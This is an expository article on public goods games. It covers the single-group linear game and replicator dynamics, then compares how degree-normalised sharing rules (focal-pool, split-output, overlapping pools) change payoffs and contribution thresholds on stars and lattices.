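# Public goods games on networks when productivity is divided by degree

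## The public goods game in a single group and in a well-mixed population

A public goods game is a model of a group in which each member can give up some of its own resources to produce something that benefits every member, including those who gave up nothing. Economists run it in laboratories to measure how much people free-ride. Biologists and physicists use it to study how cooperation can evolve among individuals who gain by not cooperating. *Public goods games* (Hauert, 2005) gives group defence, alarm calls, health insurance and public transport as examples. *Bipartite Graphs as Models of Population Structures in Evolutionary Multiplayer Games* (Peña and Rochat, 2012) adds the digestive enzymes of yeast, which a cell uses its own resources to make and which also feed the cells around it.

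The basic game has one group and one pool. On a network, players share pools with their neighbours, and some players have many more neighbours than others. A productivity factor multiplies every pool and the members split the result equally, so a unit contributed to a large pool around a well-connected player brings each member less than a unit contributed to a small one. Researchers study how much cooperation survives under these conditions and which networks help it. The standard baseline is a population with no network.

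### The linear game

Take N players. Each either contributes an amount c to a common pool or contributes nothing; the literature calls the first a cooperator and the second a defector. An experimenter (or, in the biological cases, nature) multiplies the pool by r, the productivity, and every player receives an equal share of the result. If m players contribute, the pool holds mc, grows to rmc, and pays rmc/N to each player. The payoffs are therefore:

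- defector: rmc/N
- cooperator: rmc/N − c

The game is linear because the return grows in proportion to the number of contributors. If four players have $10 each and r = 2, each $10 contribution becomes $20 and pays $5 to every player, including the contributor. The table shows one player's gain or loss relative to the starting $10.

| Other players who contribute | Gain from contributing | Gain from keeping the $10 |
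|---|---|---|
| 0 | −$5 | $0 |
| 1 | $0 | $5 |
| 2 | $5 | $10 |
| 3 | $10 | $15 |

Keeping the money pays $5 more in every row. Four players who all reason this way gain nothing, although each would have gained $10 if all had contributed.

Private and collective interest conflict exactly when r lies between 1 and N. A contribution costs the player c and brings back rc/N, a net loss of c(1 − r/N) whenever r is below N. This loss does not depend on what the others do, so defection is a dominant strategy. The same contribution adds rc to the group's total earnings at a cost of c, a net gain whenever r is above 1. If r is below 1, a contribution lowers the group's total earnings, so nobody should want it. If r is above N, a contributor gets back more than c, so self-interest alone is enough to make players contribute.

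Within any one group, a defector earns exactly c more than a cooperator, whatever the value of r. This difference matters a great deal once players learn by copying. Suppose r is 5 in the group of four and three players contribute. The contributors gain $27.50 each and the defector gains $37.50, but the defector would have gained $40 by contributing too. A player who calculates their own gain would therefore contribute in this group, while one who imitates the highest earner would defect.

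Real public goods seldom have linear returns. Hauert and McAvoy (2024), in *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games*, let productivity depend on the number of contributors. Defection then stops being dominant wherever one more contribution raises the multiplied pool by more than N times its cost. Hauert and McAvoy note that theorists and experimenters have still overwhelmingly studied the linear game.

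### Return per unit contributed

Each group member, including the contributor, receives r/N for every unit contributed. Economists call r/N the marginal per capita return, though Hauert and McAvoy use that term for r itself. In Hauert's example, an experimenter triples the pooled contributions of six players, so each dollar invested returns 50 cents to the investor.

Adding members while r stays the same lowers this return. With r = 2, a contributor gets back 67 cents of each dollar contributed in a group of three, 50 cents in a group of four and 20 cents in a group of ten. The dollar still creates two dollars in total, but more people share them. A strictly self-interested player keeps the money at any return below 1, however small the loss. People in experiments, however, respond to changes in the return even below 1. In one-shot games among three players, *How the incentive to contribute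 affects contributions* found that average contributions rose steeply with the return while it was low and then levelled off, with 80% of the variation at returns below 0.58.

*Dilemma of Dilemmas* (Shank, Kashima and colleagues, 2015) separated the effect of the return from the effect of group size. The study assigned 390 people to 99 groups of two or five, and each group played 31 rounds online. With r fixed at 1.6, going from two players to five cut the return from 0.80 to 0.32, and the share of cooperative choices fell from 63% to 24%. Raising r to 4 for the larger groups kept the return at 0.80, and cooperation was 61%. *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision* (Isaac and Walker, 1988) had similarly found that larger groups did worse when the return fell with size, but that size alone did no harm. *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods* (Isaac, Walker and Williams,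 1994) extended the test to groups of up to 100 and again found no general rule that larger groups provide less.

Group size can also affect cooperation when the return is fixed. In a second set of groups, Shank and colleagues held the return at 0.60, and cooperation rose from 35% in pairs to 60% in groups of five, although the private cost of contributing was the same. Their simulations reproduced the full pattern of results only when players' preferences included other people's earnings and equality as well as their own payoff.

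### A well-mixed population

Evolutionary game theory replaces the single group with a large population and does not assume that players calculate which strategy is best. Each player has a fixed strategy and collects a payoff from playing it. Strategies that earn more then spread through reproduction or imitation. The simplest setting is a well-mixed population, in which each player is equally likely to meet any other.

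Let x be the fraction of cooperators in a very large population from which groups of N are drawn at random. Whatever a player's own strategy, the other N − 1 members of the group include (N − 1)x cooperators on average, so cooperators and defectors receive the same average amount from other people's contributions. A cooperator also contributes c and receives rc/N from that contribution. The average payoff of a cooperator minus that of a defector is therefore c(r/N − 1), which is negative when r < N.

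The replicator equation turns this difference into a rate of change. For two strategies it reads

dx/dt = x(1 − x) × (average payoff of cooperators − average payoff of defectors),

and for the linear public goods game

dx/dt = x(1 − x) × c(r/N − 1).

The factor x(1 − x) is largest when both strategies are common and is zero when either is absent, because nobody can copy a strategy that no one uses. The sign of the change depends only on r/N − 1, so cooperation declines from any starting point when r < N and spreads to everyone when r > N. With N = 4, r = 2 and c = 1, the ratio of cooperators to defectors shrinks by a factor of e every two units of time, and a population that starts half and half has fewer than 1% cooperators after ten units. Llabrés, Sadekar and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of cooperation in nonlinear higher-order public goods games*, derived the same abrupt switch and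 checked it in simulated populations of 12,000. The results for all group sizes fell on one curve when plotted against r divided by group size.

Cooperators can win above r = N even though defectors out-earn them in every mixed group. Hauert and McAvoy identify this as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds inside every group reverses in the average over groups. A cooperator's group always contains at least one cooperator, so cooperators are in groups with more cooperators on average, and above r = N that advantage outweighs the cost of contributing. The argument needs many separate groups. If the entire population shares a single pool, defectors always earn c more than cooperators.

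Work on networks uses r = N as the benchmark. *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (Perc, Jordan and colleagues, 2017) reviews simulations in which cooperators on networks survive at productivities well below N.

### Networks

In the networks here, the nodes are players, and two players joined by a link are neighbours. A node's degree, k, is its number of neighbours. Its neighbourhood is the node and its neighbours, which makes k + 1 players. Since the size of a group is now k + 1, from here on N is the number of players in the whole network.

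Clustering is the extent to which a node's neighbours are linked to one another. The usual coefficient is the fraction of pairs of neighbours that are linked, so it runs from 0 to 1. Path length is the number of links on the shortest route between two nodes, commonly averaged over all pairs. A few standard networks recur throughout the literature.

| Network | Construction | Degrees | Clustering | Path length |
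|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | a link between every pair | all N − 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ring | nodes in a circle, each with links to the nearest few | all equal | 0 with two neighbours, 0.5 with four | long |
| Square lattice | a grid whose opposite edges meet | all 4 | 0 | fairly long |
| Star | one hub with links to n leaves, and no others | n for the hub, 1 for a leaf | 0 | at most 2 |
| Random | each possible link present with the same probability | scattered around the average | low | short |
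| Small-world | a ring with some links moved to random places | nearly equal | high if few links move | short |
| Scale-free | growth in which newcomers favour well-connected nodes | mostly low, very high for a few hubs | usually low | short |

*Public goods games on any population structure* (Wang and Su, 2024) describes how researchers generate random, small-world and scale-free networks. In a random network of 100 nodes, giving each possible link a probability of 4/99 produces an average degree of about 4. To make a small-world network, researchers start with a ring where each node has four neighbours and move one end of each link with probability p. Clustering then falls roughly as 0.5(1 − p)³, to about 0.36 at p = 0.1, while even a few long-range links shorten the paths considerably. In a scale-free network, nodes arrive one at a time and are more likely to attach to existing nodes with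 higher degree, so nodes that gain more links early tend to extend their lead.

Averages can be misleading on uneven networks. A star with 99 leaves has an average degree just under 2, but the hub has 99 neighbours and each leaf has one.

### Imitation and its rules

Most network models assume that players learn by imitation. Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, point out that such players don't need to analyze the game and just tend to copy those who do better. An update rule specifies who copies whom and with what probability, and two such rules are most common in this literature.

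Under pairwise comparison, a randomly chosen player i looks at one random neighbour j and compares payoffs, πᵢ and πⱼ. Player i adopts j's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−w(πⱼ − πᵢ))).

This is the Fermi function, which Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006) adopted from statistical physics in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*. The parameter w is the strength of selection. When payoffs are equal, a player copies the neighbour with probability one half. With w = 1, the probability is 0.88 if the neighbour earns 2 more and 0.12 if the neighbour earns 2 less, so players sometimes copy a worse strategy. At w = 0, payoffs have no effect and strategies drift at random. As w grows without limit, the probability of copying approaches 1 for a neighbour who earns more and 0 for one who earns less.

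Under death-birth updating, a random player dies and its neighbours compete to fill its place, each with a chance proportional to its fitness, a positive number that increases with payoff. Nowak, Tarnita and Antal (2010), in *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations*, also interpret the rule as learning, where a player revising its strategy copies a neighbour and is more likely to copy a successful one. If two cooperating neighbours have fitness 1.1 and two defecting neighbours have fitness 1.0, the place goes to a cooperator with probability 2.2/4.2, or 52%. The revising player ignores its own payoff, whereas under pairwise comparison it compares its payoff with another player's. This difference can change the productivity at which cooperation succeeds.

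Exact results usually require weak selection, the limit in which w is close to zero. The Fermi function is then approximately 1/2 + w(πⱼ − πᵢ)/4, which is linear in the payoff difference and keeps the algebra tractable. The usual justification is that many things besides one game affect whom people imitate. This is reasonable, but a threshold derived in this limit may not hold when payoffs strongly affect imitation.

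In a finite population where nobody experiments with new strategies, chance eventually leaves everyone with the same strategy. The fixation probability of cooperation is the probability that the whole population ends up cooperating when it starts with one randomly placed cooperator and N − 1 defectors. Without selection, each player's strategy is equally likely to take over, so this probability is 1/N. Selection favours cooperation when the fixation probability exceeds 1/N, and the critical productivity, r*, is the productivity above which this happens.

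Traulsen and Hauert show how to compute the probability in a well-mixed population. Let γⱼ be the chance that the number of cooperators falls from j to j − 1, divided by the chance that it rises to j + 1. The fixation probability is then

1 / (1 + γ₁ + γ₁γ₂ + … + γ₁γ₂⋯γₙ), with n = N − 1.

If every γ equals 1, the denominator is N and the formula gives 1/N. If the whole population shares a single pool and players update by pairwise comparison, defectors always earn c more than cooperators, so every γ equals e^(wc) and the formula gives (e^(wc) − 1)/(e^(wcN) − 1). With 100 players and wc = 0.01, that is 0.6%, compared with a neutral benchmark of 1%. The productivity r does not appear in the expression, so raising it cannot help cooperators. Wang and Su make the same point about the complete network, where defectors earn more than cooperators even when r exceeds the size of the population.

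The 1/N criterion is modest. In a population of 100, a fixation probability of 1.1% counts as success for cooperation, even though a lone cooperator would still die out 98.9% of the time. Simulation studies with stronger selection therefore tend to report the average fraction of cooperators after a long run instead. The two measures can rank networks differently.

### Who shares a pool, and who copies whom

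Perc, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues (2013), in *Evolutionary dynamics of group interactions on structured populations*, name two questions that do not arise in a well-mixed model: how groups form and who imitates whom. A network determines both. Each player earns its payoff in groups set by the network, so a cooperator may meet other cooperators far more often than it would if groups were drawn at random. Each player can also observe and copy the success of only a few others.

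The people a player plays with may differ from the people it copies. In games between pairs, both are usually the player's direct neighbours. In public goods games where each neighbourhood forms a pool, a player also shares pools with its neighbours' neighbours. On a ring where everyone has two neighbours, each player shares pools with four others but copies only the nearest two. When Peña and Rochat let players copy everyone with whom they shared a pool, cooperation rose slightly on rings and fell on scale-free networks.

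## How neighbours' contributions are pooled, multiplied and shared

On a network, the pool centred on a node of degree k has k + 1 members, so each member receives r/(k + 1), the degree-normalised productivity, for every unit in the pool. With r = 3, this is 1.5 for a node with one neighbour, 0.6 for a node with four and 0.03 for a node with 99. It is inversely proportional to the number of members, and so only roughly to the degree. For example, going from one neighbour to nine cuts it to a fifth, not a ninth.

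The expression r/(k + 1) does not fully define a game, because neighbours often have different degrees. If a player with one neighbour contributes a unit, and that neighbour has fifty neighbours, the modeller must decide whose degree to use as k and how many pools the player contributes to. Researchers have used at least three rules, all of which fit the loose description that neighbours contribute to pools, each pool is multiplied by r, and its members share the result.

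A star with one hub and four leaves is enough to show how the rules differ. The hub's neighbourhood contains all five players, and each leaf's contains two, the leaf and the hub. Degree-normalised productivity is therefore r/5 = 0.2r at the hub and r/2 = 0.5r at a leaf. In the formulas below, xᵢ is 1 if player i cooperates and 0 if it defects, kᵢ is its degree and πᵢ is its payoff.

All of these games are linear, so a list of how much each player receives from each other player's contribution describes a game completely. *Social goods dilemmas in heterogeneous societies* (McAvoy, Allen and Nowak, 2019) uses such a description, in which player i gives player j a benefit Bᵢⱼ at a cost Cᵢⱼ. The total return on a contribution is the sum of what one unit brings to everyone, including the contributor. It is r in a single group, but on a network it depends on the rule.

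### The focal-pool rule

Under the focal-pool rule, each player receives a payoff only from the pool of its own neighbourhood:

πᵢ = r/(kᵢ + 1) × Σ xⱼ − xᵢ, where the sum runs over every j in i's neighbourhood, including i.

The degree in the formula is that of the player receiving the payoff. This payoff is r times the average contribution in the player's neighbourhood, minus the player's own contribution. Flores, Vainstein and colleagues (2023) call this the focal public goods game and study it on lattices in *Heterogeneous contributions can jeopardize cooperation in the Public Goods Game*.

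A player gives up each unit only once, but it counts in several pools. A leaf's unit returns 0.5r to the leaf through the leaf's own pool and 0.2r to the hub through the hub's pool, for a total of 0.7r. The hub's unit returns 0.2r to the hub and 0.5r to each of the four leaves, for a total of 0.2r + 4 × 0.5r = 2.2r. In general, the total return on player i's unit is r times the sum of 1/(kⱼ + 1) over i's neighbourhood, so the total return is largest when the contributor's neighbours have few neighbours of their own.

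At r = 1.2, each unit a leaf contributes returns only 0.84 to the five players combined, so it lowers their total payoff even though r is above 1. A unit from the hub returns 2.64. If all five players contribute one unit, each gains 0.2 and the group gains 1. If only the hub contributes, it loses 0.76 and each leaf gains 0.6, so the group gains 1.64. A leaf's contribution raises the total payoff only when r exceeds 1/0.7, or about 1.43, while the hub's does so when r exceeds about 0.45. On a star with 99 leaves, a unit from a leaf returns 0.51r and a unit from the hub returns 49.51r.

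This rule suits situations in which people respond to the average behaviour around them. Suppose a pupil's progress depends on the average effort of the friends they study with. One hard-working friend then makes a large difference to a pupil with no other friends and a small difference to a pupil with thirty. The effect is smaller for the second pupil because the average is taken over more friends, not because the hard-working friend's effort is divided among more people.

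### The split-output rule

Under the split-output rule, the contributor's output is a fixed quantity, and the members of the contributor's neighbourhood share it equally:

πᵢ = Σ r xⱼ/(kⱼ + 1) − xᵢ, with the sum again over i's neighbourhood.

The only change is that kⱼ, the contributor's degree, replaces kᵢ, the receiver's degree. The total return on each unit contributed is r, regardless of the contributor's position in the network, because kⱼ + 1 people each receive r/(kⱼ + 1). A contribution creates value exactly when r is above 1, as in a single group.

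The benefits, however, are unequal. If everyone on the star contributes, the hub receives 0.2r from its own unit and 0.5r from each of the four leaves, for a total of 2.2r. Each leaf receives 0.5r from its own unit and 0.2r from the hub, for a total of 0.7r. At r = 1.2, the hub nets 1.64 and each leaf loses 0.16.

Under the focal-pool rule, 0.7r and 2.2r are the total amounts the whole group receives from one player's unit, whereas under the split-output rule they are the amounts one player receives when everyone contributes. The two rules swap giver and receiver, so what i receives from j's unit under the focal-pool rule is what j receives from i's unit under the split-output rule. A contributor gets back r/(k + 1) from their own unit under both rules, since giver and receiver are then the same player.

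The two rules are easy to confuse. *Cooperation and contagion in web-based, networked public goods experiments* (Suri and Watts, 2010) gives the focal-pool formula, but then describes each player's contribution as, in effect, divided equally among that player's links, which is closer to the split-output rule. This causes no error in the experiment because every player had five neighbours. On a network with unequal degrees, the formula and the description would give different games.

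In some models that split output, the contributor gets no share. McAvoy and colleagues define an "ff-good" (fixed benefit, fixed cost) as one where a producer pays c and each of its k neighbours receives b/k. *Evolution of Cooperation in a Heterogeneous Graph* has a version for pairwise games, in which a cooperator divides a fixed total benefit and a fixed total cost equally among its neighbours. Excluding the contributor widens the gap between what the hub and a leaf receive. When everyone on the four-leaf star produces an ff-good, the hub receives 4b and each leaf b/4, a ratio of 16 to 1, compared with about 3 to 1 when contributors keep a share.

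### The overlapping-pools rule

Under the overlapping-pools rule, every node hosts a pool for its whole neighbourhood. A player of degree k pays into and receives from k + 1 pools, its own and one for each neighbour. Most simulation work on networks uses this rule, including recent work such as Manfredi, Vicario and colleagues (2026), in *Public Goods Game on Complex Networks*. If player i puts cᵢ into each of its pools, and Pⱼ is the sum of the contributions to the pool that j hosts, then

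πᵢ = Σ r Pⱼ/(kⱼ + 1) − (kᵢ + 1)cᵢ, with the sum over every host j in i's neighbourhood.

Here the output is divided by the host's degree. The host may be the contributor, the receiver or a third player who is a neighbour of both.

The formula does not specify the size of cᵢ. *Disentangling Social and Group heterogeneities* (2011) describes the two standard choices. With a fixed cost per game, a cooperator of degree k contributes one unit to every pool, so its total contribution is k + 1 and grows with its degree. With a fixed cost per individual, a cooperator divides one unit evenly among its pools, contributing 1/(k + 1) to each.

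The four-leaf star has five pools. The hub's pool has five members and each leaf's pool has two. Suppose cost is per game and everyone contributes, so each player puts 1 unit into every pool they belong to. A pool of m members then collects m units, which are multiplied to rm and shared equally. Each member receives r and nets r − 1, whatever the pool's size. The hub belongs to all five pools and nets 5(r − 1). A leaf belongs to two, its own and the hub's, and nets 2(r − 1).

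With cost per individual, the hub pays 1/5 into each of its five pools and a leaf pays 1/2 into each of its two:

- The hub's pool takes in 0.2 + 4 × 0.5 = 2.2 units. It grows to 2.2r, and each of the five members receives 0.44r.
- Each leaf's pool takes in 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 units. It grows to 0.7r, and each of the two members receives 0.35r.

The hub and each leaf contribute one unit. The hub receives 0.44r + 4 × 0.35r = 1.84r, and each leaf receives 0.44r + 0.35r = 0.79r.

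In these sums, the pools contain 2.2 and 0.7, the same as the split-output figures. Under the cost-per-individual rule, each contributor splits one unit among the pools in its neighbourhood, and each host then splits the multiplied pool among its own neighbourhood. The second split passes some of the hub's advantage back to the leaves, so the outcome is a little less unequal than under the split-output rule.

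The table compares the rules on the four-leaf star. It shows how much a cooperator contributes in total, how much each player receives from that contribution, and then the payoffs when everyone cooperates.

| | Focal-pool | Split-output | Overlapping, cost per game | Overlapping, cost per individual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub pays | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Hub's contribution brings the hub | 0.2r | 0.2r | 2.2r | 0.44r |
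| Hub's contribution brings each leaf | 0.5r | 0.2r | 0.7r | 0.14r |
| Leaf pays | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Leaf's contribution brings that leaf | 0.5r | 0.5r | 0.7r | 0.35r |
| Leaf's contribution brings the hub | 0.2r | 0.5r | 0.7r | 0.35r |
| Leaf's contribution brings each other leaf | 0 | 0 | 0.2r | 0.1r |
| Total return per unit from the hub | 2.2r | r | r | r |
| Total return per unit from a leaf | 0.7r | r | r | r |
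| Hub's payoff if all cooperate | r − 1 | 2.2r − 1 | 5(r − 1) | 1.84r − 1 |
| Leaf's payoff if all cooperate | r − 1 | 0.7r − 1 | 2(r − 1) | 0.79r − 1 |
| The same payoffs at r = 1.2 (hub, leaf) | 0.20, 0.20 | 1.64, −0.16 | 1.00, 0.40 | 1.21, −0.05 |

Which cost rule is more realistic depends on what the players contribute. Toyota (2019), in *Promotion of Cooperation in Coevolutionary Public Goods Game on Complex Networks*, argues for cost per individual because cost per game in effect assumes unlimited assets. A hub with 99 neighbours would have to contribute 100 units every round, while a leaf contributes two. This objection is strong when the contribution is money or working hours, but weaker when each project brings its own cost that the player can't spread. *Networks beyond pairwise interactions* (2020) draws a similar line between costs that add up, such as taxes, and a finite resource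 that a player distributes among its games. Costs that add up fit cost per game, and a finite resource fits cost per individual. *Population Structure Induces a Symmetry Breaking Favoring the Emergence of Cooperation* argues more generally that if the act of giving matters and not the amount, there is no reason to assume that all cooperators give the same amount to each game.

### Where the rules agree

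On a complete network, every neighbourhood is the whole population, so every divisor is N. The focal-pool and split-output formulas both reduce to the game in a single group:

πᵢ = (r/N) × Σ xⱼ − xᵢ.

When all N players are linked to one another, they all take part in the same N identical pools. With cost per individual, each player puts 1/N of their contribution into each pool, so payoffs are the same as in a single pool. With cost per game, each player makes the full contribution to every pool, so payoffs are N times as large. The same holds for a group of N players who are all linked to one another and to no one else. Apart from this scaling, the rules give different payoffs only when some neighbourhoods overlap without coinciding.

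Multiplying every payoff by N doesn't change the best choice for a player who calculates it, but it can affect imitation. Under pairwise comparison, making payoffs five times as large has the same effect as making the strength of selection, w, five times as large. Similarly, in the model of Flores and colleagues, changing every contribution from 1 to c has the same effect as dividing the noise in imitation by c. Perc and colleagues describe a standard lattice model that avoids this scaling effect by dividing the payoff difference by the group size before it enters the copying probability. Without such a correction, a comparison between cost rules changes the strength of selection as well as the sharing.

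When all nodes have the same degree but the network is not complete, the focal-pool and split-output rules remain identical, since kᵢ = kⱼ throughout. The overlapping-pools rule gives a different game because its benefits reach the neighbours of neighbours. On a large square lattice, where everyone has four neighbours, a unit under the focal-pool or split-output rule brings 0.2r to the contributor and to each neighbour. Under overlapping pools with cost per individual, the contributor puts 0.2 units into each of five pools, and each member of a pool receives a fifth of what the 0.2 units produce, or 0.04r. The total for each player depends on the number of pools that player shares with the contributor:

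| Player | How many | Shared pools | Receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| The contributor | 1 | 5 | 0.20r |
| A neighbour | 4 | 2 | 0.08r |
| A player one step away diagonally | 4 | 2 | 0.08r |
| A player two steps away in a straight line | 4 | 1 | 0.04r |

In both games, a contribution returns r in total and 0.2r to the contributor, so a self-interested player has the same incentive to contribute in each. However, the neighbours' combined share falls from 0.8r to 0.32r, and players with no link to the contributor receive the remaining 0.48r.

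Perc and colleagues describe shared pools as creating effective links between players who are not neighbours. These links can change how a population evolves. In simulations of the focal-pool rule on a square lattice, Flores and colleagues found that the productivity needed for cooperators to survive was lowest, about 4.3, when imitation was moderately noisy. Perc and colleagues report that with overlapping pools, cooperators do best when imitation has almost no noise, on any lattice. Results for one rule may therefore not hold for another, even on networks without hubs.

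### Goods that one person can use without leaving less for others

All the rules so far divide something by the number of people who share it, but many goods aren't divided this way. Economists call a good rival if one person's use leaves less for others, and non-rival if it doesn't. McAvoy and colleagues use blood, which a donor can divide, as an example of a rival good. Their example of a non-rival good is a clean park, which each neighbour can enjoy in full, at least until it gets crowded. Open-source software, scientific findings and podcasts are also non-rival.

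For a non-rival good, each member of the neighbourhood receives the full benefit b of every contribution:

πᵢ = b × Σ xⱼ − c xᵢ, with the sum over i's neighbourhood.

The formula does not include k, so a contributor gets back b however many neighbours it has, and having more neighbours does not weaken the incentive to contribute. The total return grows with degree. On the four-leaf star, the hub's contribution is worth 5b to the group and a leaf's is worth 2b. With normalisation, however, the contributor's own return under the focal-pool and split-output rules is r/5 for the hub and r/2 for a leaf.

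McAvoy and colleagues call this a "pf-good" (proportional benefit, fixed cost) and again leave out the contributor's own use. If everyone on the star produces one, the hub nets 4b − c and each leaf b − c. The group gains 8b − 5c in total, which is positive if b exceeds 0.625c. In general, b has to exceed c divided by the average degree for the group to gain. A non-rival good can therefore be worth producing even when the benefit to each recipient is smaller than the cost, because several people receive it.

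Their "pp-good" has proportional benefits and proportional costs. The producer incurs a cost c for each neighbour, and each neighbour receives b. This is the usual assumption in games between pairs. On the star, the hub's total cost is therefore four times a leaf's. A fourth type, with a proportional cost and a fixed benefit, could arise when a producer divides a good and also bears a cost to deliver each portion.

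The same good can follow different rules. A blood donor who gives a fixed volume for several patients to share fits the split-output rule. A donor who tries to give every patient as much as possible, whatever the personal sacrifice, is closer to a pp-good. For grooming among primates, food sharing among magpies and vampire bats, and helping coworkers, the rule likewise depends on whether the helper has a fixed amount to give or gives more when there are more recipients.

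A rival good may also be indivisible. A reviewer's report on a manuscript, for example, helps one author, and the journal rather than the reviewer chooses which one. McAvoy and colleagues show that, under weak selection, giving the whole good to one randomly chosen neighbour favours producers under the same conditions as dividing it equally among all neighbours. Each neighbour's expected benefit is the same either way, and only expected payoffs matter when selection is weak. The equivalence may fail when imitation responds strongly to payoffs, because a neighbour who happens to receive the whole good has an unusually high payoff.

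Overlapping pools suit a different situation, in which people run separate joint projects and the participants in each project share its proceeds. A researcher who leads one collaboration and takes part in four others is like the hub. The cost-per-game rule applies if each collaboration requires a fixed amount of work, and the cost-per-individual rule applies if the researcher has one working week to divide among all five.

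### Dividing the output, the contribution or the payoff

In models with overlapping pools, researchers may divide by degree at three points, each involving different players. Any of these divisions is commonly called normalising by degree.

| What the modeller divides | Whose k + 1 | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Output of a pool | the host's | Each member receives a smaller share of a larger pool's output |
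| Contribution | the contributor's | A cooperator with more pools puts less into each |
| Payoff | the receiver's | A player with more pools counts each one for less |

Dividing the output gives the degree-normalised productivity, which is included in every version of the overlapping-pools rule above. Dividing the contribution turns cost per game into cost per individual. This changes how much a cooperator puts into a pool, but each unit in the pool still returns r/(k + 1) to each member.

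These two divisions are hard to separate on an ordinary network because a node's k + 1 is both the size of the pool it hosts and the number of pools it joins. A modeller can separate them by specifying the groups directly instead of deriving them from neighbourhoods. *Disentangling Social and Group heterogeneities* does this with groups that all have m members, while the number of groups a player joins, q, varies widely. Each unit contributed then returns r/m to every member of the group, and a cooperator contributes either 1 or 1/q to each group. Contributions can therefore vary with a player's connections while productivity stays the same in every group.

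Specifying groups directly may also be more realistic. Perc and colleagues give an example of six people working in four groups. Linking every two people who share a group produces a network with one hub and five other players. Reconstructing the groups from the neighbourhoods then gives six groups, one of which contains all six people. They point out that real collaborations tend to be similar in size however many collaborators a person has overall. But on scale-free networks, neighbourhood pools produce a few very large groups, where the degree-normalised productivity is lowest.

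The remaining division applies to the payoff. A player's accumulated payoff is the sum of its earnings from all k + 1 pools it takes part in, and its averaged payoff is that sum divided by k + 1. Wang and Su use averaged payoffs for their main results and accumulated payoffs as a variant. *Evolutionary dynamics of pairwise and group cooperation in heterogeneous social networks* (2025) also uses averaged payoffs, and gives some pools more weight to allow them to meet more often than others.

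With cost per game and everyone cooperating, averaging removes the hub's advantage on the star, because the hub's payoff of 5(r − 1) and the leaf's 2(r − 1) both become r − 1. Averaging is easy to confuse with cost per individual because both bring a cooperator's cost down to one unit. However, cost per individual reduces what a well-connected player gives to others, while averaging reduces what that player receives from them.

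Suppose r = 4 and only the hub of the four-leaf star cooperates. The hub's payoff is 0.44r − 1 = 0.76 under either method. With cost per individual and accumulated payoffs, each leaf receives 0.14r = 0.56, which is less than the hub earns, so the leaves have reason to copy its cooperation. With cost per game and averaged payoffs, each leaf's total of 0.7r is averaged to 0.35r = 1.4, which is more than the hub earns, so the leaves have no reason to copy it.

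On a network where everyone has the same degree, averaging divides every payoff by the same number, which only weakens selection. On other networks, the choice between averaging and accumulating payoffs needs a justification. Wang and Su say that accumulation matches the intuition that people add up what they earn from different groups, and that averaging helps with normalisation and theoretical analysis. A person with ten profitable projects normally ends up richer than a person with one. Averaging makes more sense if people judge a strategy by how well it does in a typical project.

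## What self-interested players contribute, node by node

In a single group, every self-interested player contributes once the productivity r exceeds the group size. On an irregular network, the required r differs from node to node, and the sharing rule determines whether hubs or leaves start contributing at a lower r.

### The productivity at which contributing pays

Under the focal-pool and split-output rules, a player of degree k gets back r/(k + 1) for each unit it contributes, so it gains from contributing when r exceeds k + 1, the size of its neighbourhood. Its neighbours' degrees make no difference.

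Under overlapping pools, the neighbours' degrees do matter. A cooperator puts equal amounts into k + 1 pools, and the pool that j hosts returns r/(kⱼ + 1) for each unit. The player therefore gains from contributing to all its pools when

r × (average of 1/(kⱼ + 1) over the hosts of those pools) > 1.

A self-interested player contributes only if r exceeds the harmonic mean of the pool sizes, an average that gives small pools the most weight. The condition is the same for cost per game and cost per individual, because a cooperator who contributes k + 1 times as much also gets back k + 1 times as much. Averaging payoffs doesn't change the condition, since averaging divides the cost and the return by the same number.

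If every node has degree k, all the pools have k + 1 members and every rule gives the threshold k + 1. The threshold is 3 on a ring where everyone has two neighbours and 5 on a square lattice. On a star, the thresholds differ.

| Star | Hub, focal-pool or split-output | Leaf, focal-pool or split-output | Hub, overlapping pools | Leaf, overlapping pools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 leaves | 5 | 2 | 25/11 ≈ 2.27 | 20/7 ≈ 2.86 |
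| 99 leaves | 100 | 2 | 2.02 | 3.92 |
| Very many leaves | grows without limit | 2 | tends to 2 | tends to 4 |

With overlapping pools, the hub of a large star puts nearly all of its contribution into pools of two, each of which returns r/2 per unit. A leaf puts half its contribution into its own pool of two and half into the hub's pool, which returns almost nothing to it, so its return is about r/4 per unit.

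The same reasoning works on other networks. A player of degree k whose neighbours are all very large hubs gets a useful return only from its own pool. That pool receives 1/(k + 1) of the player's contribution and returns r/(k + 1) on that part, so the player's threshold is close to (k + 1)², which is 9 for a player with two neighbours. The threshold for a very large hub whose neighbours all have two neighbours is only about 3.

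### A dilemma for some players and not for others

As in a single group, a player faces a social dilemma when its contribution would raise the total payoff but lower its own. On the four-leaf star this happens in the following ranges of r:

| Rule | Dilemma for the hub | Dilemma for a leaf |
|---|---|---|
| Focal-pool | 0.45 to 5 | 1.43 to 2 |
| Split-output | 1 to 5 | 1 to 2 |
| Overlapping pools | 1 to 2.27 | 1 to 2.86 |

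At r = 2.5, the leaves contribute out of self-interest under the first two rules, but the hub does not. Under split-output, each leaf gains 0.25 from its own unit. The hub would lose 0.5 by contributing, although its unit would bring 0.5 to each of the four leaves. Under overlapping pools, the hub contributes and the leaves do not. With cost per individual, the hub gains 0.1 from its unit and a leaf loses 0.125.

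Wang and Su note that the dilemma may disappear once r exceeds the group size, but an irregular network has no single group size. In a large scale-free network where each newcomer makes two links, the average degree is about 4 and the average neighbourhood has about five members, but half of the nodes have only two neighbours. At r = 3.5, well below the average neighbourhood size, all of those players gain from contributing under the focal-pool and split-output rules. Cooperators in a simulation at this productivity are therefore not necessarily making a sacrifice. Players who imitate their neighbours may also defect even where contributing would pay.

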